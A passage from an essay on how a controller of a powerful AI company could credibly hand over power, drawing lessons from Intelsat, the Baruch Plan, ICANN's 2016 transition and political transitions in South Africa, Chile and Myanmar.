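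A more serious difference is which side gains strength over time. Europe accepted poor terms in 1964 because it expected to be stronger when the members negotiated again. With AI, the leader may be the one in a stronger position by then. Forethought concedes that the United States would in that case be less willing to trade later influence for early control, and it leaves open whether anyone could enforce the commitments against a member with a decisive strategic advantage. An interim agreement for AI would therefore need to do more at the start than the 1964 agreement did.

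### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up the atomic bomb, which no other country had, and the talks stalled over who should go first. Two of its scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had predicted during the war that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They saw international control as the only lasting protection. In March 1946 an American government plan, the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, proposed putting the most dangerous activities under an international agency. Its covering letter raised the question of American security while the plan took effect, since the United States would have to reveal information not generally known.

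The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June, telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Baruch, 1946, *The Baruch Plan*). According to *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, an Australian diplomatic document, he proposed that countries first agree on a system of control, put it into effective operation and set up punishments for violations. Only then would the United States stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the new authority full information about how to make them. Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishments.

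Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. Smith (1946) reported in a telegram from Moscow that under this proposal countries would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Gromyko wanted the stocks destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect, and most of the details of control could come later.

Each country proposed an order of steps that left the other relying on it to take the last one. Under Baruch's order, the Soviet Union would have admitted foreign inspectors to its mines and factories while the United States still had its bombs. If the Americans then refused to give them up, they would also have had a good idea of where to drop them. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 essay that looks for lessons for AI, calls the American side of the bargain a "pinky promise". Under Gromyko's order,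 the United States would have destroyed its bombs before inspectors could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building its own. It would have given up its main counterweight to the Soviet army, which was much larger than the American forces left in Europe, in return for a promise.

Smaller steps might have helped, but they were hard to design. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, so even a few hidden ones would have mattered a lot. A country that revealed how to make bombs could not take the knowledge back. Intelsat's members mainly risked money and influence at each step, and could survive a disappointment.

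A better sequence might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Soviet records in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which reviews the years from 1944 to 1951, finds that radical schemes for international control can attract broad support, though it may be shallow. The talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and the UN dissolved its atomic energy commission in 1952.

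With AI, some steps are easier to divide than others. Two rival powers could each move 5% of their advanced chips into jointly guarded data centres, check the result and then move another 5%. Model weights are harder to hand over in stages, like the secret of the bomb, because a rival that copies them once can keep them for good. If one side has to reveal its weights before the other gives up anything comparable, the negotiators will probably face Baruch's problem.

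### Recipients who are not ready

The arithmetic of the ten steps favours giving recipients real power early, but they may not know how to use it. Elections and appointments can produce an assembly with no experience of AI, and some decisions about a dangerous model might have to be made in hours. Intelsat's assembly met every two years, and its board about every six weeks. GAO found that by the 1990s Intelsat's decision-makers thought the intergovernmental process was too slow for a changing market, which was one reason they came to favour privatisation. The Forethought writer who proposed an international AGI project lists bureaucracy and worse decisions among his main doubts about it, and says he has become more hesitant since first writing the proposal.

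Recipients may also use power for themselves. Most governments chose their state telephone company to represent them in Intelsat, so many of the people advising on whether new satellite systems would do harm came from established telephone businesses. An AI assembly drawn from existing AI companies, or from ministries that depended on them, could have the same conflict of interest.

A controller who never intends to leave can make all these objections too. In an 1825 essay, the historian Thomas Macaulay mocked politicians who thought no people should be free until they were fit to use their freedom. He compared them to a man in an old story who would not go into the water until he had learned to swim. Colonial governments used this argument so often that the UN General Assembly declared in 1960 that inadequate preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence".

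Belgium's departure from the Congo that year supports both sides. In 1955 a Belgian academic, Jef van Bilsen, caused an outcry by suggesting independence in thirty years, but it came in five. The new country had very few university graduates and no Congolese army officers, and its army mutinied within a week. So handing power to unprepared recipients can be dangerous. But Belgium had run the colony for half a century and decided whom to educate and promote, so it was largely responsible for the lack of preparation. The controller of an AI company would have similar influence over how much the recipients could learn, because it would decide which information and staff they could consult.

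Waiting gives the controller time to change its mind. Suppose that five more years of preparation would cut the chance of a disastrous mistake by the recipients from 20% to 10%. If there is a 5% chance each year that the controller changes its mind, the chance that it reneges within the five years is about 23%. On this rough calculation, waiting is worthwhile only if the mistake would be more than twice as bad as losing the handover altogether. A mistake with advanced AI might be that bad, but a controller that asks for more time should have to justify those numbers to somebody who can refuse.

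Intelsat partly solved this problem in its second stage, when the members took over the decisions and kept Comsat on to run the satellites under a fixed-term contract. Recipients of an AI company could make the same arrangement with its managers. They could also let the managers act alone in an emergency, with any such decision lapsing unless the assembly confirmed it. Replacing a manager who has missed a deadline takes much less expertise than running a data centre, so recipients can receive the power to replace managers before they take over operations.

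## Giving recipients their own powers first: the ICANN transition

On 30 September 2016 the United States gave up its oversight of the internet's naming system. The people taking over had insisted on getting their own powers first, including the power to dismiss the directors of ICANN, the organisation that runs the system. They have now had those powers for ten years, long enough to see how much they use them.

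### What the United States controlled

Computers find each other on the internet by numerical addresses, and the domain name system translates names such as wikipedia.org into those numbers. The root zone, at the top of the system, is a short file that lists every ending, such as .org or .de, and the servers responsible for it. Whoever controls this file can in principle add an ending or remove one. Somebody also has to hand out blocks of addresses and keep registers of technical codes. Engineers call all this work the IANA functions, after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority.

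ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a California nonprofit. Until 2016 it handled changes to the root zone under a contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce. ICANN prepared each change, NTIA authorised it, and the American company Verisign edited the root zone file.

NTIA seldom used its power to review changes, as Rosenzweig (2021) notes in *The IANA Transition at Five*. It had more influence through the contract, because it could choose another contractor. In March 2012 it cancelled the tender for the next contract because no bid met its requirements, and ICANN had to apply again to keep the work.

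### Sixteen years late

The US government planned from the start to hand over its role. Drazek, Carter and colleagues, who all worked on the eventual transition, quote its reasons from a policy paper of June 1998. More and more users lived outside the United States, for example, and it was becoming less appropriate for American research agencies to direct and fund the system. The paper set a deadline of 30 September 2000 for the handover, but the old arrangement continued after that. In 2005 the Bush administration announced that it would keep its role in authorising changes to the root zone.

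The government did loosen its hold in other ways. In 2006 it replaced its original memorandum with ICANN with a Joint Project Agreement. In 2009 the two signed an Affirmation of Commitments, which ended the government's general supervision of ICANN and left only the IANA contract. In return, ICANN promised regular reviews of its performance by teams of participants in its work. NetChoice (2016), a trade association of internet companies, told Congress that NTIA's role was by then "greatly diminished" and that other governments had come to resent it.

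That resentment was making the role harder to keep. In 2012 members of the UN's telecommunications agency debated giving governments more control over the internet. The next year Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American electronic surveillance. The surveillance had nothing to do with ICANN, but the revelations made people abroad less willing to trust the United States with the system.

NTIA (2014) announced on 14 March that it intended to transfer its role to the "global multistakeholder community", meaning the companies, engineers, governments, campaigners and users who take part in ICANN's work. It asked ICANN to bring them together to write a plan. The plan needed their broad support and had to strengthen their role, keep the system secure and stable, satisfy the customers of the IANA services and keep the internet open. NTIA would not accept a plan that replaced it with a government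 or an intergovernmental body.

### Why the community wanted powers first

The United States was the controller, and the community was the recipient, which would use its control through ICANN. Many in the community did not trust ICANN. According to CircleID (2014), Milton Mueller, a professor who studies internet governance, warned that ICANN wanted autonomy "like all organizations" and that others would have to keep it in check.

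ICANN had disappointed people before. In 1998 it considered a worldwide membership with elections, according to the trade site BTW Media. Internet users around the world elected five of its directors in 2000, but ICANN soon abolished those seats.

While NTIA could still take the contract elsewhere, ICANN's board had a reason to satisfy the community. Once the contract ended, the board could have put off any reform it had only promised. In London in June 2014, all the groups in the body responsible for generic names (endings such as .com and .org) issued their first joint statement, which asked for a way to hold the board accountable. The statement led to a working group on accountability (CCWG-Accountability), which divided its reforms into those that had to be in place before the contract ended and those that could wait.

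NTIA supported this sequence. In December 2014 its head, Lawrence Strickling, said that the US government would not leave until the community had dealt with ICANN's accountability as well as the technical plan, and that it was prepared to extend the contract by up to four years (The Register, 2014). This gave the board a reason to stop resisting, because further resistance would prolong American oversight.

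The board still tried to limit the reforms. In August 2015 the working group proposed making the community ICANN's only member, a status that carries extensive rights under California law. The board objected and offered binding arbitration instead. The group settled for the narrower status of "sole designator", which lets the community appoint and remove directors, and wrote the community's other powers separately into the bylaws.

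By then the board could hardly refuse. It had promised in 2014 to pass the group's recommendations on to NTIA, and NTIA would not accept a plan without broad community support. Washington opponents of the handover were also watching for failure, and the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Must Reject the ICANN Transition If Accountability Falls Short* cited the board's objections. The working group needed more than 221 calls and meetings and 13,900 emails to finish its proposal, according to eco's *CCWG-Accountability Delivers Report to Chartering Organizations* (2016).

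ICANN sent the complete plan to NTIA on 10 March 2016, and on 9 June NTIA found that it met the conditions. Republicans in Congress had already used budget laws to stop NTIA from spending money on giving up its role. Domain Mondo's *NTIA's IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal Assessment Report* (2016) noted that Representative John Shimkus expected his colleagues to try again. In September Senator Ted Cruz failed to get a new ban into a temporary spending bill. Four states then sued, arguing among other things that the government was giving away public property without Congress's approval. On 30 September a federal judge in Texas refused to stop the handover, and the contract expired that night.

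Less than six weeks later Donald Trump, whose campaign had opposed the handover, won the presidential election. Drazek and colleagues say the process took a year longer than NTIA and ICANN had planned. The extra year got the community much better terms, but another year's delay would have left the decision to an administration that might have cancelled the handover.

### The machinery built before the exit

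The community divided the technical planning among the people who used each service. One group wrote a plan for names, another for addresses and a third for technical codes, and a coordinating group combined the three plans. Meanwhile, the accountability group tested its reforms against 38 imagined crises, which it called stress tests.

In scenario 14, CCWG-Accountability's *Annex 15* (2016) describes ICANN escaping its obligations to outsiders by, for example, ending the Affirmation of Commitments. Either side could cancel that agreement, which would have ended the regular reviews of ICANN's performance. The working group therefore required ICANN to put the reviews into its bylaws, which the board cannot change without giving the community a chance to object. Under those bylaws, ICANN must review its accountability and transparency at least every five years.

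Stress test 15 was a hypothetical scenario in which ICANN left a country where it faced legal action. It led to a rule that ICANN's articles of incorporation, which tie it to California, can change only if three-quarters of the directors and the community agree.

ICANN also moved the IANA work to a separate company, Public Technical Identifiers, which it controls and pays under a contract. Community teams review the company's service and can recommend giving the naming work to another operator. ICANN's board can reject a recommendation, but the community can make the board reconsider. This separation makes the work easier to transfer, which partly replaces the threat that NTIA's contract once provided.

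Anyone ICANN has harmed can ask for an independent review of whether it broke its own rules. Each side chooses one panellist, and those two choose a third. The panel's decision binds ICANN, and a court can enforce it. The bylaws also require a permanent pool of at least seven panellists. ICANN still listed the pool as unfinished in October 2021, five years after the transition, but in the meantime the parties could choose panellists from outside the pool.

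The most important new body is the Empowered Community, a California association that exists only to use its powers over ICANN. Its five members represent address registries, managers of country endings such as .de, groups concerned with generic names, individual users, and governments. The community formally appoints 15 of ICANN's 16 voting directors, and the other is ICANN's president. Before taking office, each of the 15 must sign an irrevocable letter of resignation that takes effect if the community validly removes them, so a removed director cannot keep the seat by refusing to resign.

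The powers differ in how much support they need and in what happens if nobody acts, as this summary of ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* shows:

| Decision | Support needed among the five bodies | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Budget or strategic plan | Four to reject | It takes effect |
| Ordinary bylaw change | Three to reject | It takes effect |
| Change to a fundamental bylaw or the articles | Three to approve | It fails |
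| Sale of nearly all ICANN's assets | Four to approve | It fails |
| Dismissal of all directors except the president | Four to dismiss | The directors stay |
| Independent review on the community's behalf | Three to begin | There is no review |

In every case, the community can act only if no more than one body objects. If the community challenges a board decision based on the governments' joint advice, the governments' committee cannot vote and the thresholds adjust.

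### From a complaint to a California court

Suppose an internet user objects to ICANN's budget. The user has 21 days from the official notice to persuade one of the five bodies to take up a petition, usually on a point that somebody raised when the budget was open for public comment. That body then has seven days to find a second one to support it. If it finds one, everyone has up to 21 days to discuss the petition in a public forum, and the five bodies have another 21 days to decide. Four must vote to reject the budget. The whole process can take 70 days.

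If the board ignores the result for 30 days, the community can ask for mediation. If that fails, three bodies can start an independent review. ICANN pays for the community's lawyers in the review, and the panel should decide within six months. ICANN then has 30 days to comply. If it still refuses, the community can sue in any court with jurisdiction over ICANN, most obviously a state or federal court in Los Angeles, where ICANN has its headquarters. ICANN has agreed not to argue that the association lacks the right to sue. If a director refuses to leave, the community can go to court without taking these steps first.

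The community has an outside enforcer but must agree among itself before using it. Neither a single user nor any one of the five bodies can start most of these proceedings alone.

### The sale that California stopped

In November 2019 the Internet Society, a nonprofit, announced it would sell the registry that runs .org to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Charities and campaign groups worldwide use .org addresses. Earlier that year ICANN had removed the limits on .org prices, despite objections from more than 3,000 commenters. Ethos planned to borrow $360 million for the purchase. A former ICANN chief executive was involved on the buyer's side. Many users expected higher prices or worse service.

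ICANN had to decide whether to allow the transfer. The address registries' body was the first to use the community's new right to inspect ICANN's documents, but ICANN gave it less than it wanted, as Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal* recounts. In April 2020 California's attorney general, who supervises nonprofits in the state, wrote to ICANN raising serious legal and practical concerns about the sale, and the board blocked the sale fifteen days later.

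Drazek and colleagues count this as a success for the new arrangements. They argue that the board knew the community could challenge it, so the community had influence without having to act. Rosenzweig thinks the board gave way only because of the attorney general. Both had a stake in the debate, since Drazek and colleagues helped to prepare the reforms and Rosenzweig had urged the Senate to have them tested before the United States left permanently.

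The timing supports Rosenzweig. None of the five bodies had started a petition, and the community has no direct veto over contracts to run top-level domains such as .org. It would have had to prove that the board had broken ICANN's rules, or dismiss the board. But the attorney general might have paid less attention without the public campaign, and the reforms had made it harder for ICANN to leave California.

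Rosenzweig also criticises ICANN for letting Verisign raise .com prices in 2020, although over 98% of more than 9,000 public comments opposed the increase. ICANN's chief executive announced his decision a day after receiving the staff's summary of those comments. The episode is weaker evidence that the handover went wrong, because the Commerce Department had itself relaxed its limit on .com prices in 2018.

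Independent review has had more effect. In 2016, Nu Dotco won the auction for the right to run .web with a $135 million bid that Verisign had secretly financed. Afilias, which lost the auction, complained, and in May 2021 a panel found that ICANN had broken its own rules by failing to deal with the complaint. ICANN had to pay more than $1.1 million towards the cost of the case. But the ruling came almost five years after the auction and only sent the question back to ICANN. Few users could wait that long or pay for such a case.

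### The reviews that did not happen

Nobody has used the Empowered Community to reject a budget, remove a director or dismiss the board. In 2022 Drazek and colleagues took this as a sign of careful design and a board that avoided provoking the community. Rosenzweig attributed it to the difficulty of getting such different groups to agree. He overstated this difficulty by writing that all of them must approve, when three or four are enough, but events over the next few years supported his broader point.

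In May 2025 ICANN's board indefinitely postponed the next accountability review, although the five-year limit had already passed. The board wanted the community to examine the whole system of reviews first. *ICANN's mighty overlord flexes on transparency* (Murphy 2025) points out that volunteers were already struggling to keep up with the number of procedures. The users' body, the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), asked the other four groups to join a formal request for the board to reconsider. It was the first such petition since 2016, and none of the four joined.

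On 3 May 2026 the board approved a bylaw change allowing it to suspend the reviews for up to two years, with a further 90 days to restart them. The users' body, ALAC, petitioned to reject the change. Its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) calculates that the next accountability review might not produce recommendations until September 2029, more than nine years after the last one. In a separate letter, ALAC (2026) suggested that ICANN might do better to stay in breach of its bylaws than to get around them in this way.

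The petition needed a second supporter within a week. Reynoso (2026), who chairs the country-code body's council, told the users that the body had discussed the petition at a special meeting and declined to support it. The address registries asked their regional communities and received no comments in favour, according to the NRO's *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community* (2026). The other two bodies did not support it either, and the petition ended on 9 June without a public forum or a vote.

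The users complained that the other bodies had dismissed their earlier petition without explanation. But BTW Media reports that the country-code body gave its reasons publicly in 2025. It shared the concern about delays but thought ICANN should rethink the reviews before starting another. So it may have agreed with the board about the pause, and the process prevented one group from speaking for everyone.

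Because of the protection that stress test 14 produced, ICANN can no longer cancel the reviews on its own. But it first delayed them and then changed the rule, and the change took effect because too few bodies objected. If the working group had made the reviews part of the fundamental bylaws, the board would have needed three bodies to vote for the pause. It might well have persuaded them, but they could have demanded a firm date for restarting the reviews in return.

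The community does use its power of approval. It approved changes to fundamental bylaws in 2023, and in July 2026 four bodies approved two more, about how ICANN monitors the IANA naming work, while the governments abstained. Most people already supported these proposals, so the approvals are stronger evidence that the procedure works than that the board fears it. People given power over an AI company would have similar trouble noticing and opposing gradual changes. Rules that expire unless these recipients renew them would protect the recipients better than a right to object.

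### What the United States kept

ICANN is still subject to American courts, sanctions laws and California's attorney general. Brazil and several other governments objected to this in a minority report in 2018. The Commerce Department also kept a separate agreement with Verisign that lets the department limit .com prices. Verisign still edits the root zone, and American agencies, including NASA, run some of the servers that distribute it.

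The new powers restrain ICANN's board but do not bind the United States. Congress could try to retake control by passing a law, and ICANN would have to defend itself in American courts. When Ukraine asked ICANN in 2022 to revoke Russia's top-level domains, such as .ru, ICANN refused, saying it had no authority to impose sanctions. It would probably have found a lawful order from the US government much harder to refuse.

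### A small power to give up

The United States arguably gave up very little. It almost never used its power over the root zone, and using it aggressively could have destroyed that power. The root zone matters only because network operators around the world choose to rely on it. If Washington had deleted a hostile country's domain ending, operators elsewhere could have copied the root zone file and restored the entry. Such a split would have been disruptive, since the two versions could send people to different places, but the possibility of one made American control fragile.

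Keeping the role also hurt the United States diplomatically, because governments that wanted the UN to run the internet could point to American control as a reason. So the United States may have needed little or no threat of a penalty to keep its promise. A company on the verge of very powerful AI would give up far more by handing over power.

Even so, the United States gave up its oversight of ICANN sixteen years after its own deadline, and it reversed its policy along the way and nearly kept the role. If a government found it this hard to give up a power it hardly used, a controller with a valuable power is unlikely to give it up on time just because it said it would.

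The more useful precedent may be ICANN's board, which accepted limits on its own power because NTIA would not release ICANN from its oversight without them. An AI company could be in the same position if it needed a government licence or approval to change its legal structure. The government could withhold its consent until the recipients had the power to dismiss directors and go to court. This would work only if the government wanted to help the recipients and the company still needed its permission.

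ICANN's safeguards would also need to be faster and more independent to control an AI company. Advanced AI systems could make many important decisions during a 70-day petition. Rosenzweig points out that the Empowered Community relies mostly on part-time volunteers and on ICANN's own staff for administrative and technical help. It therefore gets much of its information from the people it is supposed to check. People receiving power from an AI company would need experts and computing capacity that the company could not withdraw. Courts would also have less power over a company with a decisive strategic advantage than over ICANN, which depends on contracts and on network operators' cooperation.

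## Outgoing rulers, reserved powers and outside judges

The United States could give up its oversight of ICANN without fearing that the new managers would imprison American officials. Dictators and minority governments have more to fear from a handover. Once their opponents control the police and the courts, these rulers may lose their property, their freedom or their lives, and they have little reason to trust a promise of mercy from people who are about to become much stronger. The recipients, for their part, doubt that the rulers will go.

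Negotiators have dealt with this in two ways. One is to give the outgoing side guarantees, such as an amnesty, a share of cabinet posts or seats in parliament. Guarantees raise *H*, the value of life after the handover in the earlier inequality, so a smaller penalty is enough to make the ruler leave. Many guarantees are reserved powers, rights that the departing controller keeps after the handover. The other way is to have an outside judge check that the new rules match what the two sides agreed.

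### South Africa's two stages

In 1990 South Africa's white minority government opened negotiations with the African National Congress (ANC), Nelson Mandela's liberation movement. Both sides accepted that the country needed a new constitution but disagreed about who should write it. The ANC insisted that only elected representatives could write it. The government was willing to give up power but wanted to help set the rules first, because any fair election would give its opponents control of an elected assembly. This disagreement nearly ended the talks, according to the Constitutional Court's judgment of September 1996 (reproduced by MalawiLII).

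In November 1993, South Africa's negotiators agreed to create the new constitution in two stages. They wrote an interim constitution themselves and attached 34 principles that the final one would have to follow, including regular elections, independent courts, a bill of rights and powers for the provinces. Voters would then elect a parliament that would also serve as the constitutional assembly, with two years to write the final text and a two-thirds majority needed to pass it. The text would have no legal force until a new Constitutional Court certified that all of it complied with the principles. A summary of the Constitutional Court's *Certification of the Constitution of the Republic of South Africa 1996* (1996) describes the interim constitution as a bridge between the old order and the new.

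The ANC won the election of April 1994 with almost 63% of the vote. It had 312 of the 490 members of the constitutional assembly, 15 short of two-thirds. This shortfall gave the minority parties only limited protection, because the assembly could have put a disputed text to a referendum, where 60% would have been enough. But the court would have had to certify that text against the 34 principles too, so the principles protected the minority even if it lost the referendum.

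The outgoing side also got a share of power, which was due to end in 1999. Any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the lower house was entitled to cabinet posts, and any with at least 80 could name a deputy president. The National Party, which had governed under apartheid, won 82 seats, and its leader, F. W. de Klerk, became one of Mandela's two deputies. *Dealing with Dictators* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2014) describes another clause, which protected soldiers, police officers and civil servants from replacement once the new government took office. In 1992, Joe Slovo, a communist leader allied with the ANC, had suggested such "sunset clauses", which expire after a set time.

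The day after the assembly adopted the final text in May 1996, the National Party announced that it was leaving the government. De Klerk objected that the new constitution did not continue power-sharing after 1999. So the guarantee lasted only about two years in practice, but those were the years when the outgoing rulers had the most to fear and the army and civil service could most easily have obstructed the change.

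Some people think the ANC conceded too much. Albertus and Menaldo write in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018) that the apartheid elite kept control of much of the economy and that inequality was higher two decades later than at the end of apartheid. This is hard to blame on clauses that expired in 1999. Some of it may come from other parts of the settlement, such as protection for property, and some from what the ANC did with the power it had.

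### A clause the court refused

The assembly adopted its text on 8 May 1996 with the support of about 86% of its members. The court heard arguments for nine days in July, and on 6 September it unanimously refused to certify the text.

One of its objections concerned two watchdogs, the Public Protector, who investigates misconduct in government, and the auditor-general. The principles required the constitution to safeguard their independence, but the assembly's text let a simple majority of the lower house dismiss either one for misconduct, incapacity or incompetence. A governing party with a majority could therefore have removed an official who was investigating it, if it could find grounds. In its history of the case, the Constitutional Court also lists weak protection for fundamental rights and a loss of provincial autonomy among the text's failures. The assembly raised the threshold to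 two-thirds and passed an amended text on 11 October. The court approved it on 4 December in *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution* (1996).

The change mattered in March 2014, when the Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, found that President Jacob Zuma had improperly benefited from public spending on his private home. The ANC then had 264 of the 400 seats, more than half but three short of two-thirds. Nobody can know whether it would have tried to dismiss her under the original clause. Two years later the Constitutional Court ruled that Zuma had to repay some of the money. Parliament can still remove a Public Protector under the higher threshold, as it did in 2023 when it voted 318 to 43 to remove one of Madonsela's successors.

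The court needed no police to enforce its refusal, because the text could not take effect without its approval. The refusal also returned no power to the old regime, because an elected government was already in office and continued under the interim constitution while the assembly corrected the text. The delay therefore did not reward the outgoing side, as it could have if the old controller had stayed in charge until the court was satisfied.

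The judges made their ruling easier to accept by keeping to a narrow task. They compared the text with the principles and offered no opinion on whether its political choices were wise. Where a clause had two reasonable meanings, they chose the one that complied. They also said the assembly should be able to correct the faults without much difficulty.

The outgoing side still took a risk by trusting the judges. Mandela appointed them after the election, although four of the eleven had to come from the existing bench and a judicial commission drew up the shortlist for six others. One appointee, Albie Sachs, had been a prominent ANC member. Yet the court sent back the text of the side that had appointed it, which was better evidence of its independence than any rule about appointments.

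But the court could use this power only once. Its certificate was final, and the judges noted they could not correct it even if they later found an obvious mistake. The principles did not bind later parliaments either. A large enough majority can amend the constitution today in ways the negotiators of 1993 would have rejected, so the minority's lasting protection comes from ordinary courts and the rules for amendment.

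### Chile's timetable

In Chile, the outgoing regime wrote the new constitution without its opponents. The commanders of the army, navy, air force and national police had seized power in 1973 and formed a junta, with the army's commander, Augusto Pinochet, as president. Their constitution won approval in a plebiscite on 11 September 1980 and took effect six months later. The plebiscite had no electoral registers and gave opponents little chance to campaign.

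The constitution set a timetable for a return to civilian rule. Pinochet would serve eight years as president, and the commanders would then agree on a single candidate for the next eight. If voters rejected this candidate, Pinochet would stay for another year and hold competitive elections. The commanders chose Pinochet himself, and he expected to win. On 5 October 1988, 56% of valid votes went against him.

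Pinochet may have accepted this because he was less powerful than many people thought, as Barros (2002) argues from the junta's own records in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*. The commanders made laws together and had to be unanimous, so any of them could stop Pinochet from changing the timetable. Barros also finds that the constitution, once in force, constrained the junta itself, although it is usually seen as a tool for controlling Chile's future democracy.

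The regime had created a constitutional tribunal, which reviewed the junta's most important laws before they took effect. In 1985 the junta planned to open an independent electoral court only after the plebiscite, but the tribunal ruled that the court had to supervise the plebiscite too. The ruling made open fraud much harder, and voter registers and party observers at the polls let the opposition run its own count.

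On the night of the vote, the government's first announcements showed Pinochet ahead. Then the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, told reporters outside the presidential palace that the opposition had won. By Matthei's later account, Pinochet asked the other commanders for emergency powers that night and they refused. Refusing was in their interest, because the constitution gave each of them a veto and promised the armed forces a secure place after the handover. A commander who helped Pinochet break it would have depended on his goodwill from then on. Like the strong court in Myerson's model, the commanders could act against a ruler as soon as he broke the rules.

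A model in *Constitutions as Credible Constraints on Despots* (Bandeira, 2024) helps explain why their veto mattered. A ruler who wants to break a promise must either bribe enough legislators to approve or repress those who object. Suppose there are 100 legislators. If all of them must approve, a single one can block him, but he may only have to repress that one. If only one must approve, he can bribe that one. Under majority rule he has to bribe 51 or repress 50, and either is difficult.

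By this reasoning, a ruler can get around a junta's unanimity rule by removing whoever objects. This was harder in Chile because the objectors commanded their own armed forces, but it was still possible. In 1978 Pinochet and the other two commanders dismissed Matthei's predecessor, Gustavo Leigh, who had criticised Pinochet's growing power. Ten years later, Pinochet had no allies among the other commanders.

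### Fifteen years of reserved powers

Patricio Aylwin, the opposition's candidate, became president in March 1990, but he could not dismiss Pinochet, who remained commander of the army until 1998 and then became a senator for life. Aylwin's coalition had won 22 of the 38 elected Senate seats, but another nine senators were appointed, at first by institutions that the old regime controlled. With their support, the other side could outvote the coalition by 25 to 22.

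The electoral system helped the outgoing side too. Each district had two seats, and the leading list of candidates won both only if it got more than twice as many votes as the next. A list with just over a third of the votes could therefore take half the seats. Reforms in 2005 abolished the appointed senators and allowed the president to dismiss military commanders, but the electoral system lasted until 2015.

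Chileans got an elected government in 1990 but waited 15 years for one that fully controlled the armed forces. That was a serious loss, though a bloody confrontation in 1988 might have been worse. The old regime's supporters could also accept elections, since they had won 44% of the vote in the plebiscite and had parties that could compete.

Pinochet's guarantees did not protect him abroad. British police arrested him in London in October 1998 on a Spanish judge's warrant, and he spent more than 16 months in custody, mostly under house arrest, before Britain sent him home on health grounds. The people who take over from a ruler can promise only what they control. A ruler who expects foreign courts to ignore an amnesty may refuse to leave or demand control of an army instead of a written guarantee.

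### Myanmar's army takes everything back

Myanmar's generals kept an army, and their 2008 constitution gave the armed forces a quarter of the seats in each house of parliament. Constitutional amendments needed more than three-quarters of the votes, so even if every elected member backed one, it could not pass without at least one soldier's vote. The commander-in-chief chose the ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs, so he also controlled the police. He could take over the whole government under a state of emergency.

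The National League for Democracy (NLD), led by Aung San Suu Kyi, won Myanmar's November 2015 election by a wide margin. A clause about foreign relatives in the army's constitution kept her from the presidency, so the party created a new office from which she directed the president. Writing before the 2021 coup, Albertus and Menaldo described the army as resisting these moves and using its quarter of the seats in parliament to protect the constitution.

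In early 2020 the NLD proposed a sunset clause that would cut the army's share of seats to 15% after the next election, 10% after the one following and then 5%. The army's members blocked it. In November the NLD won 396 of the 476 seats open to election, and the army's party won 33. The army alleged massive fraud, but independent observers found none large enough to have changed the result. On 1 February 2021, hours before the new parliament was due to meet, soldiers arrested Suu Kyi and the president. A vice-president whom the army's members had nominated took over, declared an emergency and transferred power to the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, who had been due to retire that July.

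The generals had reserved powers at least as strong as those in Chile, and the NLD had no legal way to take them away. Several differences may explain why these powers did not satisfy the army. Chile's outgoing side could win about 40% of the vote, while the army's party in Myanmar was close to irrelevant. Under the insurance theory, people accept limits on power because they expect to be in both government and opposition, but the generals could expect only opposition. One man also commanded all of Myanmar's armed forces, so there was no colleague with his own troops who could refuse him.

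No judge intervened either. Myanmar had a constitutional tribunal, but all nine members resigned in 2012 after the lower house voted to impeach them over an unpopular ruling. Elected politicians had helped weaken an institution they might later have needed.

The generals' reserved powers also lowered *F*, the expected penalty for reneging, because they commanded the army and the police. Sudan's army, which had promised elections in 2019, broke its word too. Bandeira recounts that in 2021 it ended a power-sharing charter with civilians by taking full control in a coup.

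### How often the old regime writes the rules

Albertus and Menaldo studied 122 transitions to democracy between 1800 and 2006. In 80 of them, about two-thirds, the new democracy began under a constitution inherited from the dictatorship. Only 26 of the 80 later annulled it. South Africa is missing from their list, apparently because their definition of democracy requires a change of governing party.

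They then compared each country with itself over time, allowing for worldwide changes. In democracies with inherited constitutions, government was smaller by about 1.8% of national output than in democracies that had written their own. Taxes on income and profits were lower by about 0.6% of output, and spending on health, education and housing was about 0.5% lower. These differences are noticeable but not enormous.

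Countries that amended an inherited constitution spent more on these services than countries that did not, by about 3.8% of output. The difference is so large that the amendments probably cannot explain all of it. A popular movement strong enough to change a constitution may also be strong enough to win higher spending.

Albertus and Menaldo estimate that the old dictator's death raised the rate of amendment or annulment of inherited constitutions by 156%. Economic crises made change more likely only after he died. They suggest that allies can rally around a former ruler while he is alive, and that the next generation of politicians has fewer crimes to answer for. Chile's main reform came sooner than this pattern would predict, while Pinochet was still alive, although he had resigned from the senate in 2002.

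Albertus and Menaldo also tested whether these constitutions protect the people who write them. For the period from 1875 to 2004, they identified 113 leaders who were the last to rule before a democracy took over, and checked what happened to each within a year of leaving office. Of the 54 whose constitution outlasted their rule, 5 (9%) went into exile or prison and none was killed. Of the other 59, 14 (24%) went into exile or prison or were killed.

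A dictator strong enough to impose a constitution may also be strong enough to frighten off prosecutors, in which case the constitution itself might do little to protect him. To address this, the study used differences in the age of the state and the effectiveness of the old legislature, and argued that these affected a leader's fate only by making such a constitution possible. That is debatable, because a working legislature full of the leader's friends might protect him directly.

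The one-year limit also leaves out later arrests and trials. South Korea's Chun Doo-hwan left office in 1988 and was sentenced to death in 1996, though the sentence was later commuted. Pinochet was arrested eight years after he gave up the presidency. So in these figures the constitutions are associated only with a safer first year, which may be the year a departing ruler worries about most.

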